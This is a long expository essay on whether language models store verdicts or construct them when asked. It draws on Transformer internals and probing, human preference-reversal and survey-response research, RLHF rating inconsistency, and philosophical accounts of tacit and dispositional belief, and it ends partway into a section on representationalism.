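# Stored Beliefs and Answers Constructed When Asked in Language Models

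## What it means for a model to store a belief or construct an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. If a model answers that the Nile is longer than the Danube, it may have held that belief before the question, or it may have formed a judgment about the two rivers only when asked. People tend to treat such answers as reports of beliefs the model already held. Psychologists have long debated the same issue in people, whose preferences sometimes seem to form only when an interviewer asks for them, and philosophers disagree about whether an answer worked out on request counts as a belief at all. With language models, anyone with access to the model's internal numbers can also look for the judgment there.

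The Nile is about 6,650 km long and the Danube about 2,850 km, so the correct answer to "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" is yes. A model could arrive at that answer in several ways.

The model's training text may have compared the two rivers often enough that the model encodes the verdict itself. A stored answer is a verdict that the model encodes before anyone asks, so it only has to read the verdict out when it answers.

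Alternatively, training may have stored the lengths of the Nile and the Danube in the model but not which river is longer, so the model compares the lengths when asked. If the comparison works reliably, the answer will be the same whether someone asks if the Nile is longer, asks if the Danube is shorter, or asks for both rivers in order of length. A stable construction is an answer like this, which the model works out when asked and which stays the same however the question is worded.

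Alternatively, the model may have no firm basis for its answer. It agrees that the Nile is longer than the Danube, but when someone else asks whether the Danube is longer, it also says yes. This is an unstable construction, an answer the model works out when asked and which depends on wording, format or other features that shouldn't matter.

Someone who only reads replies can spot the unstable case but will struggle to tell the other two apart, since in both the model consistently answers yes. The line between storing and constructing is also slightly blurred. Few texts compare the Nile with the Danube, but many call the Nile the longest river in the world. A model that encodes only the latter fact needs one short step to conclude that the Nile is longer than the Danube, which barely meets the definition of construction. A model can also store a false verdict, or construct one very consistently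 from wrong lengths, so neither storage nor consistency shows that an answer is true.

The river example concerns a fact, and other kinds of judgment may work differently. Nobody has written down the probability that the Danube will fall below a given level next August, so a model asked for it probably has to construct an estimate, even if it stores everything the estimate needs. No outside fact settles a preference, such as which river the model would rather write a poem about. And if a user tells a model mid-conversation to pick a river, the weights cannot already contain a record of that pick, because the conversation took place after training ended.

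### From text to answer

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (both are called "words" here). How it processes them depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Ordinary conversations don't change the weights, which stay the same until a company retrains the model and releases a new version. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods that let models keep learning, describes the usual way of training as static and treats continual learning as a research direction.

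Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. Most current models compute them with some version of the Transformer, the design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Each word starts out as a list of numbers (512 in the original design) that also encodes the word's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main steps. The first, attention, compares each position with others in the text and mixes in information from them, giving more weight to those that match better. A small network then transforms the list at each position separately. In "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?", for example, attention could carry information about the Nile forward to the word "Danube" or to the question mark, and later layers could compare the two rivers there.

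After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every word it could write next. For the river question, the probabilities might be 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". Software then picks a word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The picking step is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives word $i$ a score $z_i$, the word's probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At temperature 1, the model in the example answers "Yes" with probability 0.8. That probability rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and drops to about 0.67 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable word, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

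A model that answers "Yes" eight times and "No" twice to the same question is not necessarily unstable, because its probabilities may be steady and the variation may come only from sampling. Instability in the sense defined above means that an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the rivers, shifts the probabilities, for instance lowering the probability of "Yes" from 0.8 to 0.3. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of the problem by treating a belief as one hidden quantity behind many answers, any one of which may reflect it only noisily. Such a quantity could summarise a stored answer or a stable construction equally well.

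The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next word. It includes the user's question, the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer, and any reasoning the model has already written. Reasoning written before the final answer is called chain of thought. A model that writes "the Nile is about 6,650 km, the Danube about 2,850 km" before answering yes at least appears to be constructing its answer in the written text, and it can use those two figures to produce every later word.

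### What can last from one conversation to the next

When a person closes a chat, no process inside the model continues to compare the rivers. Even during a conversation, the record of what was said is in the text. Anthropic tells users of its programming tool, Claude Code, that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", so the tool sends the whole context again with each new message. Servers often keep activations for a few minutes or an hour to avoid recomputing them. But Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, points out that these activations hold "no information" beyond the text, because the same model could compute them again from the same text.

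In products with a memory feature, a process may well run between conversations, but its output still reaches the model through its context. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes up what ChatGPT should carry forward. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads transcripts of old sessions and produces a tidier store of memories. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", where it becomes part of the context.

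That leaves few places for a lasting verdict on the rivers. It could be in the weights, in the context, or in the activations that the model computes from the context. Or no verdict exists anywhere between questions, and the weights only make the model reliably reach the same one each time. In that case, the weights encode a way of getting to the answer, together with whatever facts that takes. This is easy to mistake for a stored verdict because it also depends on the weights.

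Another puzzle is what would hold the belief. In a separate essay, Wilder lists three candidates: the model by itself, the model plus a developer's instructions, and the model plus an entire conversation. An instance is a model together with one particular context. Two instances of the same model share all their weights but can still answer differently, for example if one has an article in its context with a wrong figure for the Danube.

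Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* notes that earlier turns under Claude's name need not come from Claude. A developer can insert a turn such as "I've picked a river," and the model will continue from there. If the rest of the context is the same, the model computes the same activations from that turn as it would if it had generated the turn itself.

### Why later words cannot change earlier activations

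A text might mention the Nile in Egypt, then the Danube in Vienna, and then end with the question "Which river is longer?" In most language models, the activations at the word "Vienna" are the same whether the text continues with that question, continues with a different one, or stops there.

The reason is a restriction on the attention step. In the part of their model that writes text, Vaswani and colleagues prevented each position from drawing on later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that later words do not exist yet when a model generates text, so training has to imitate that condition.

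One blocked layer would prove little if information could leak backwards through the others. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) closes this gap with a short induction. At the bottom of the stack, the numbers for a word depend only on the word and its position. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activations at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer computes

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

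which involves nothing to the right of $i$. If the activations one layer down do not depend on later words, then these do not either, and the argument climbs from the bottom layer to the top.

So anything a researcher finds in the activations at "Vienna" was there before the question. If the question came first, every activation after it could depend on it, and a verdict found at "Vienna" would no longer show that the model had reached one unprompted.

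According to *Prompt Cache* (2023), one-way models like these "account for most LLMs", but not all models are one-way. The original Transformer also had an encoder, in which every position could draw on the whole input, including later words.

Up to the point of sampling, a model is a fixed calculation on the text, so identical contexts give identical activations. In practice, the activations can differ slightly because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines trace most of the variation that users see at temperature 0 to servers processing many requests together, since the size of the batch changes the order of the sums. These small differences can tip a near tie between "Yes" and "No", but they do not amount to a private memory.

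Suppose a user tells a model to choose a river at random and keep the choice to itself. Apart from rounding differences, randomness enters only when the model samples tokens, and those tokens are part of the text. So if two runs contain exactly the same words, including any reasoning, any river the model has "chosen" is the same in both.

### Reading a verdict from the activations

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's activations. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) uses probes to look for belief-like representations.

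For the rivers, a researcher could write several hundred texts that each mention two rivers, and label each text by whether the first river is longer. The researcher would then run the model on the texts and record the activations $h$ at a chosen word and layer. Training the probe means finding weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the first river is longer and negative when it is not. The researcher would then test the probe on rivers left out of the training texts. Nobody knows beforehand which layer carries the information, so a commenter on *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post about probing models for beliefs, advises training one probe per layer and choosing among them on held-out data.

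A probe that succeeds before the question arrives does not prove that the model has stored a verdict. Suppose the activations contain only the two lengths, each of which a linear probe can read. The difference between the two readings is also a linear function of the activations, so a probe trained on "which is longer" can do the subtraction even if the model has not. To rule this out, researchers need further controls, or an experiment that changes the activations and checks whether the answer changes too.

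A probe's failure to find a verdict is also ambiguous, because a verdict stored in the weights might not appear in the activations until the model is asked about it. This explanation does not apply to a choice the model supposedly made earlier in the conversation but never wrote down. If that choice exists, the activations must already hold it, though perhaps in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

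### What each possibility predicts

Related questions can distinguish cases that rewording a question cannot. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examines whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. The verdict that the Nile is longer than the Danube isn't enough to work out whether it is more than twice as long, but the two lengths are (it is). If a developer changed the stored length of the Danube to 9,000 km, a model that compares lengths should switch its answer, while one that retrieves a separate verdict should still answer that the Nile is longer.

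If a model has already named the river it chose, it can copy the name from the context when it reports the choice later, so researchers learn very little from its consistency. They learn more when a user asks the model to settle on a river without naming it, and to reveal the name several turns later.

| Test | Stored answer | Stable construction | Unstable construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Same answer, unless an odd wording fails to call it up | Same answer | Answer shifts with wording or format |
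| Probing before the question | May find the verdict; an unwritten choice must already be in the activations | May find the ingredients, such as the two lengths, but the model has not yet computed a verdict | Finds no verdict that predicts the answer across wordings |
| Related questions | May disagree with the verdict if the model stores it apart from the lengths | Agree with one another, because they draw on the same lengths | Often contradict one another |
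| Later report of an earlier, unwritten choice | Matches what the activations held when the model was told to choose | Same river each time, though the model settles on it only when asked to reveal it | Changes with how or when the user asks |

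## Evidence that people construct preferences when asked

Economic theory traditionally treats a person as having a complete ranking of the available options and choosing the highest. If so, the same option should come out ahead whether the person chooses between two options or prices each one, just as the heavier of two stones is the same on a pan balance as on a sliding scale. In 1971, two psychologists published experiments in which people's choices and prices favored different gambles.

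### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. The two bets had almost the same average payoff, at \$3.95 and \$3.94.

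The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Choosing one option while pricing the other higher is called a preference reversal. Few students made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher. The students who reversed had rated their original choices just as strong as the other students had rated theirs.

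Careless answering could produce some reversals even in people with one settled preference, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone would look like. The results for six of the pairs were:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | $a$ = 8.5% | $b$ = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | $c$ = 3.1% | $d$ = 45.9% |

Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability $p$, misreports that preference with probability $r$ when choosing, and misreports it with probability $s$ when pricing. Then $b = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$, with similar expressions for the other three cells. Solving them for $p$ gives

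$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)} \approx 0.29.$$

But $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of $p$ fits. The nearest value, $p = 0.5$, would make $b$ and $c$ equal, but $b$ is more than ten times as large as $c$.

Reversals also occurred in a further experiment in which 14 students played the bets for money. The students gave each answer three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. An interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available shows that one student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times, priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which the student prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer without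 having played either bet, and the experimenter could start again. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change.

The proposed explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. Changing the relative size of the losses affected which bets students chose but not the prices they gave, while changing the relative size of the prizes affected the prices but not the choices.

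In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 88% of all players priced the long shot higher, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A player's choice therefore barely helped predict which bet the player would price higher.

Economists saw this as a threat. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments and designed a study to remove them, but the reversals still occurred.

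### Does a reversal show that no preference existed?

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed two decades of this work and concluded that people often build preferences while answering. It opens with a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic sides with the third, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments.

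Preference reversals alone don't show that people construct preferences when asked. A person might have a stored ranking, report it when choosing, and be bad at naming prices. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by also asking people to choose between each bet and an amount of cash set between their two stated prices. Someone who asks \$6 for the long shot but would rather have \$5 than play it has overpriced it. Overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and only 10% involved circular preferences. That is roughly what we would expect if people had stored preferences but priced bets badly.

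However, Slovic points out that calling the prices "overpricing" doesn't show that the choice is the true preference. In another study, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in whatever would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which method reveals people's real ranking, and neither does if they had no ranking before they were asked.

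### Methods of choosing that depend on the task

If people construct preferences when asked, they need a procedure. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) compared ten procedures. In the most thorough, a person multiplies an option's score on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. With a lexicographic rule, a person considers only the most important attribute and chooses the option that does best on it. With elimination by aspects, a person goes through the attributes in order of importance and discards every option that falls below a cutoff on each one.

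The researchers ran all ten procedures on computer-generated problems and counted the elementary steps each took, such as reading a value or comparing two. They scored accuracy so that the thorough method got 1 and random choice got 0. When some attributes mattered far more than others, the lexicographic rule scored about 0.9 with roughly 40% as many steps as the thorough method. When the attributes mattered about equally and some options were worse than others in every respect, adding up the unweighted values scored 0.89 with about half as many steps. Under a tight limit on steps, the thorough method fell as low as 0.2 in one setting because it reached the limit before considering every option, while elimination by aspects dropped only from 0.69 to 0.56.

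Sixteen Duke University students chose between bets on a screen that hid the probabilities and payoffs behind boxes, which they opened with a mouse. With 15 seconds per decision they opened about 17 boxes, compared with 35 when they had unlimited time, and spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also shifted slightly towards comparing all the bets on one attribute at a time, but this shift narrowly missed statistical significance. Changing how much the probabilities varied had a much larger effect on the order in which they searched.

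Different procedures favour different options. Someone who compares only the most likely outcomes of the two bets above weighs a \$4 win against a \$2 loss and takes the safer bet. Someone who compares only the prizes takes the long shot. A deadline could therefore change what a person prefers without changing their values. To use these procedures, a person still has to know which attributes matter most, just as a model needs the lengths of the Nile and the Danube to compare them. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, extend the argument to shopping, but claim only that consumers often lack well-defined preferences.

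### Survey answers as samples

Opinions raise the same problem. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions several times over four years. Many people switched sides. Answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of opinion should have made them match less well. On one issue, Converse found that the data fit a model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else had none and picked a side at random. Under this model, people with no opinion switch sides between two interviews half the time, so if 20% of respondents switch, about 40% have no opinion. Political scientists call the answers these people give non-attitudes.

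Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought this went too far. They also rejected the main alternative, that people have stable attitudes which vague questions measure badly. In their data from 1980, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months apart, when about 30% would have done so by chance. They propose that most people hold reasons to favour each side of most issues, which they call considerations, and answer a question by averaging over whichever considerations come to mind. This depends partly on chance, but people are more likely to recall considerations they have thought about recently.

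For example, suppose 80% of a person's considerations about government spending are liberal. If one consideration comes to mind per interview, the person gives the liberal answer with probability 0.8, and the answers in two interviews match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If five come to mind and the majority decides, the liberal answer has probability 0.94 and the two answers match with probability 0.89. So a person's answers vary between interviews but lean the same way over the years, and they should vary less for people who think about politics more, since more considerations come to mind. Earlier studies had found both patterns.

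One teacher interviewed in 1987 strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. People can also base their answers on considerations raised by earlier questions in a survey. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

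Zaller and Feldman also asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered. Respondents whose remarks in both interviews all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks split evenly repeated their answer 50% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, though there were at most 11 such respondents on each issue.

The sampling model treats an answer as a small sample of considerations, so it predicts that getting people to think of more considerations first will make their answers steadier. It didn't, and among less informed respondents the answers became less steady. The comparison was flawed because only one version of the survey explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue, which removed more of the people without views. But Timothy Wilson and colleagues had separately found that asking people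 to explain their attitudes made their reports less reliable, perhaps because reasons are easier to put into words than feelings and so crowd them out. The sampling model can account for this if some samples are unrepresentative, but it then predicts less.

The model also does not fit everyone. It allows for activists whose considerations all support the same position. Kinder (2006) argues in *Belief systems today* that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes. Zaller, later reviewing his own version of the theory, accepts that it overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

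### The order of thoughts

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, adds an account of which considerations come to mind first. They started from the endowment effect, in which people who have just been given a mug typically want at least twice as much money to give it up as other people think it is worth. According to query theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, one at a time. They think of more answers to the first question than to the rest, and those answers make later ones harder to recall. Owners begin with reasons to keep the mug, while non-owners begin with reasons to prefer the money. The usual explanation is instead that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

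To measure this, the researchers had people list their thoughts as they arose. If thoughts that raise the mug's value have median position $M_i$ in the list, thoughts that lower it have median position $M_d$, and there are $n$ thoughts in all, the score is $2(M_d - M_i)/n$. It is 1 when every favourable thought comes first and −1 when every unfavourable one does. Owners scored higher than non-owners, as predicted. Because this order could have been a side effect of ownership rather than a cause of the price, the researchers also told people which kind of reason to list first. Reversing the natural order shrank or removed the endowment effect. This is better evidence of construction than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the order of thinking and prices changed as a result. However, being told to list reasons for selling might also hint at the answer the experimenter expects.

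### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with above-median digits offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, students with digits in the highest fifth offered \$56 on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered \$16.

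Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this combination coherent arbitrariness. They found it again when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. People whose initial question mentioned 50 cents asked for more money than those whose question mentioned 10 cents, but both groups asked for more to hear longer noises. A single person's prices would therefore look sensible and consistent, with no sign that an irrelevant number had set their level.

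Agreement between related answers does not establish that a person has a stored value, since they can invent the first answer and fit the later ones to it. Researchers dispute how strong the anchor's effect is. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect.

### Separating storage from construction

All these experiments change how people are asked. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park instead looked, in 1986, at when a person could have made up their mind. In one of their experiments, people listened to a conversation and only afterwards learned that they had to judge whether one of the speakers would suit a particular job. They had to make a memory-based judgment, built from whatever they could recall. People who know in advance that they will have to judge can make an on-line judgment, updating a verdict as they listen and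 storing it. ("On-line" here has nothing to do with the internet.)

Comparing people's judgments with what they remember helps distinguish the two kinds of judgment. If people build the verdict from memory, those who recall more good points than bad should judge the speaker more favourably. If they stored the verdict earlier, they may have forgotten the details behind it, so what they recall need not match it. Hastie and Park found that memory and judgment matched when the request for a judgment came as a surprise, and much less reliably when people could judge as they went along. So people do both, depending partly on whether they had a reason to reach a verdict before being asked.

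Political opinions look more like memory-based judgments. Zaller and Feldman found that people's answers to policy questions had an average correlation of about 0.70 with the thoughts they reported immediately afterwards, though some of those thoughts may have been justifications for an answer already given. When people reported their thoughts first, the correlation was about 0.40, which is weaker but harder to explain as after-the-fact justification. Zaller and Feldman also note that even the strongest advocates of on-line judgment had found evidence of it only for opinions about people, not policies.

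For estimates of facts, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler devised a different test in 2008. They asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Write each guess as the true value plus a personal bias $b$ plus random error with variance $\sigma^2$. One guess has an expected squared error of $b^2 + \sigma^2$. If the random errors in the two guesses have correlation $\rho$, their average has

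$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. When the second guess came immediately, the gain was about a tenth of what people would get by averaging their guess with a stranger's. When it came three weeks later, the gain was about a third. If people read out the same stored number each time, $\rho$ would be 1 and averaging would not improve accuracy.

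The gain from averaging grows over three weeks, which fits better with people drawing a new guess each time from a range of possibilities than with people inaccurately reporting one stored number. The second guess would be biased towards the first until people forgot the first one. Inaccurate reporting could also produce a gain, but there is no obvious reason why that gain should grow with the delay. People could still store the range, in which case they would construct a number each time from stored information about airports, which differs both from having one fixed estimate and from having none.

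### Preferences that people discover or already have

Charles Plott, who had tried to make preference reversals disappear in 1979, proposed a rival explanation in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. On this view, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and the answers to trust are the ones they give after experience. Slovic reports some support for this from two later studies, which finally eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

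But training people out of inconsistency doesn't show that they discovered preferences they already had. Someone who loses money in every round will learn to make their prices match their choices, and could do so by settling on either bet. Experimenters can test between the two accounts by giving people high or low anchors. If people are discovering existing preferences, both groups should converge on the same values with practice, whereas if they are constructing them, each group should become consistent around its own anchor. In the noise experiment, the gap between the anchor groups lasted through repeated trials. This counts against Plott to the extent that the original result holds up, though participants didn't lose money for being inconsistent.

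Itamar Simonson raised a different objection in 2008. He accepted that context influences many choices but argued that researchers had focused on finding such effects and neglected inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions that may lie dormant until a person meets the right object. Someone may like a new kind of product at first sight, and the wording of a question has little to do with it. This argument is easier to accept for tastes in food or comfort than for prices, since a disposition to enjoy a wine doesn't include a dollar amount. An inherent preference is also closer to a stable construction and isn't a stored answer in the sense used here, because the person has no verdict on the product before encountering it.

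### Ratings used to train language models

Companies train language models partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these ratings may be non-attitudes or constructed on the spot, especially when they concern values.

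In a dataset called PRISM, some annotators rated the same or similar material more than once, and 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful a request is, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed only in its technical wording. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of annotators' rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. Researchers run the same kind of rewording test on models.

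Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as misreading the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings. The sorting also relied on the content being rated. A greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model could seem balanced to someone one day and evasive to the same person the next.

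In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, so their inconsistency did not average out. This result is hard to interpret, because an annotator who rates everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they thought about the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better model. They also accept that an annotator who prefers one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They worry about ratings that depend on the wording or the order of presentation, because a model trained to predict those ratings can learn to respond to the same irrelevant features.

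## Whether an answer worked out on request can count as a belief

Many answers that people work out only when asked still count as things they already believed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild. Few people have ever considered this, yet most would say they believed it all along. Their brains can hardly contain a separate record for every garment that zebras don't wear, so they presumably work out the answer when the subject comes up. By contrast, if people construct a preference only when an interviewer asks for it, it seems natural to say that they didn't have it before.

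### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Philosophers call a belief explicit if the person has a mental representation of its content, and tacit if the person believes it without one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides explicit beliefs into occurrent ones, which are active, and standing or dispositional ones, which are stored but not in use. Its example of a tacit belief is that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, which people can easily derive from things they already believe. By that standard, a model that stores the lengths of the Nile and the Danube tacitly believes that the Nile is longer, even if it has never compared them.

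William Lycan argued in *Tacit Belief* (1986) that it is hard to say where tacit belief stops. We can't count everything a person would agree to if asked, because the question may prompt a new opinion. Nor can we count everything that follows from what the person believes, or anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem. Requiring the derivation to be easy helps, but ease comes in degrees. In language models, speed is a poor guide to how easy a derivation is. A model that answers in one word uses the same number of layers whether it retrieves a stored answer or compares two lengths. An answer that takes two pages of chain of thought looks more like a theorem than an obvious inference.

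Robert Audi drew a sharper distinction in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). Someone with a dispositional belief has already formed it and only has to recall it, while someone with a disposition to believe hasn't formed the belief but would on considering the matter. Audi thinks that much of what philosophers call tacit belief is really a disposition to believe, so most of us believed nothing about zebras and overcoats until the subject came up. On this view, a model that stores which of the two rivers is longer has a dispositional belief about it. If the model stores only the lengths, it has beliefs about the lengths and a disposition to believe that the Nile is longer. If it says yes whichever river the user names first, it has only a disposition to say yes.

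Audi's distinction applies to what the model believed before the question and doesn't settle whether the model believes the answer after working it out. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. His example of an occurrent attitude is the judgment that France has won more medals than Australia. A person could reach that judgment by comparing two totals, and it would still be a genuine judgment. A model's judgment about the rivers could likewise be genuine but last no longer than the conversation.

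When an answer is worked out still matters for explaining behaviour. Dennett imagined four people who learn in different ways that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. They store different things, but all say yes when asked whether it happened. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) explains this by saying that each of them can derive the answer when prompted. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of beliefs as internal representations, was willing to count such unformed beliefs as beliefs, but denied that they explain what anyone does. If Fodor is right, a tacit belief that the Nile is longer can't explain anything a model wrote before it made the comparison.

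### Judging belief by behaviour

Some philosophers think that what is stored inside someone hardly matters to whether they believe something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Eric Schwitzgebel describes Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Rudolfo behaves just as a human would, so it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. Dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, hold that believing something means being disposed to act and react in ways that fit it.

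A single disposition is not enough for belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by Schwitzgebel, borrows Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. That person will readily say so, agree with others who say so, and object to anyone who denies it. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* adds private reactions, such as drawing conclusions and feeling surprise, and allows for in-between cases in which it is not quite right to say that a person believes something or that they don't. A model that answers yes when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Danube, corrects a user who says otherwise, and lists the rivers in the right order has many of the dispositions that go with the belief, whether it retrieves the answer or works it out each time. If it answered yes but listed the Danube as the longest, that would count against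 belief, or at least make it an in-between case. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that, on Schwitzgebel's account, a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. But Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified concept, written "belief*", which sets the question of consciousness aside.

Interpretationists, among them Dennett and Donald Davidson, ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system makes its behaviour easier to predict. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this test to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they propose that a model in a given conversation tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. The attributed beliefs and desires must be fairly simple and predict behaviour well. An answer worked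 out on request meets that standard as easily as a stored one if it stays the same when the question is reworded, since "it believes the Nile is longer" predicts the replies in both cases. If the answer changes with the wording, an observer would have to know how each question was worded to predict the reply, and attributing a belief would add nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the general form of this argument the robustness strategy, in which critics undercut a reason for thinking that a model has a mind by showing that some humanlike behaviour breaks down under small changes.

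Dennett and Davidson also accept that two incompatible interpretations can fit a person equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. That would describe the respondents in Slovic's review who preferred one road safety programme when choosing and another when filling in a missing number. The same could be true of a model whose yes-or-no answers fit one ranking of the rivers and whose lists fit another.

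This standard may be too easy to meet. To avoid claiming too much, Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would then quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He adds that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. Interpretationists can reply that attributing desires to ELIZA helps us predict very little that we couldn't already predict from its short list of rules. A model could pass their test whether it stored its answer or constructed it when asked.

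### Looking for an internal state

Representationalists hold that to believe something, one must have an internal representation of it that is available for reasoning and for deciding what to do.

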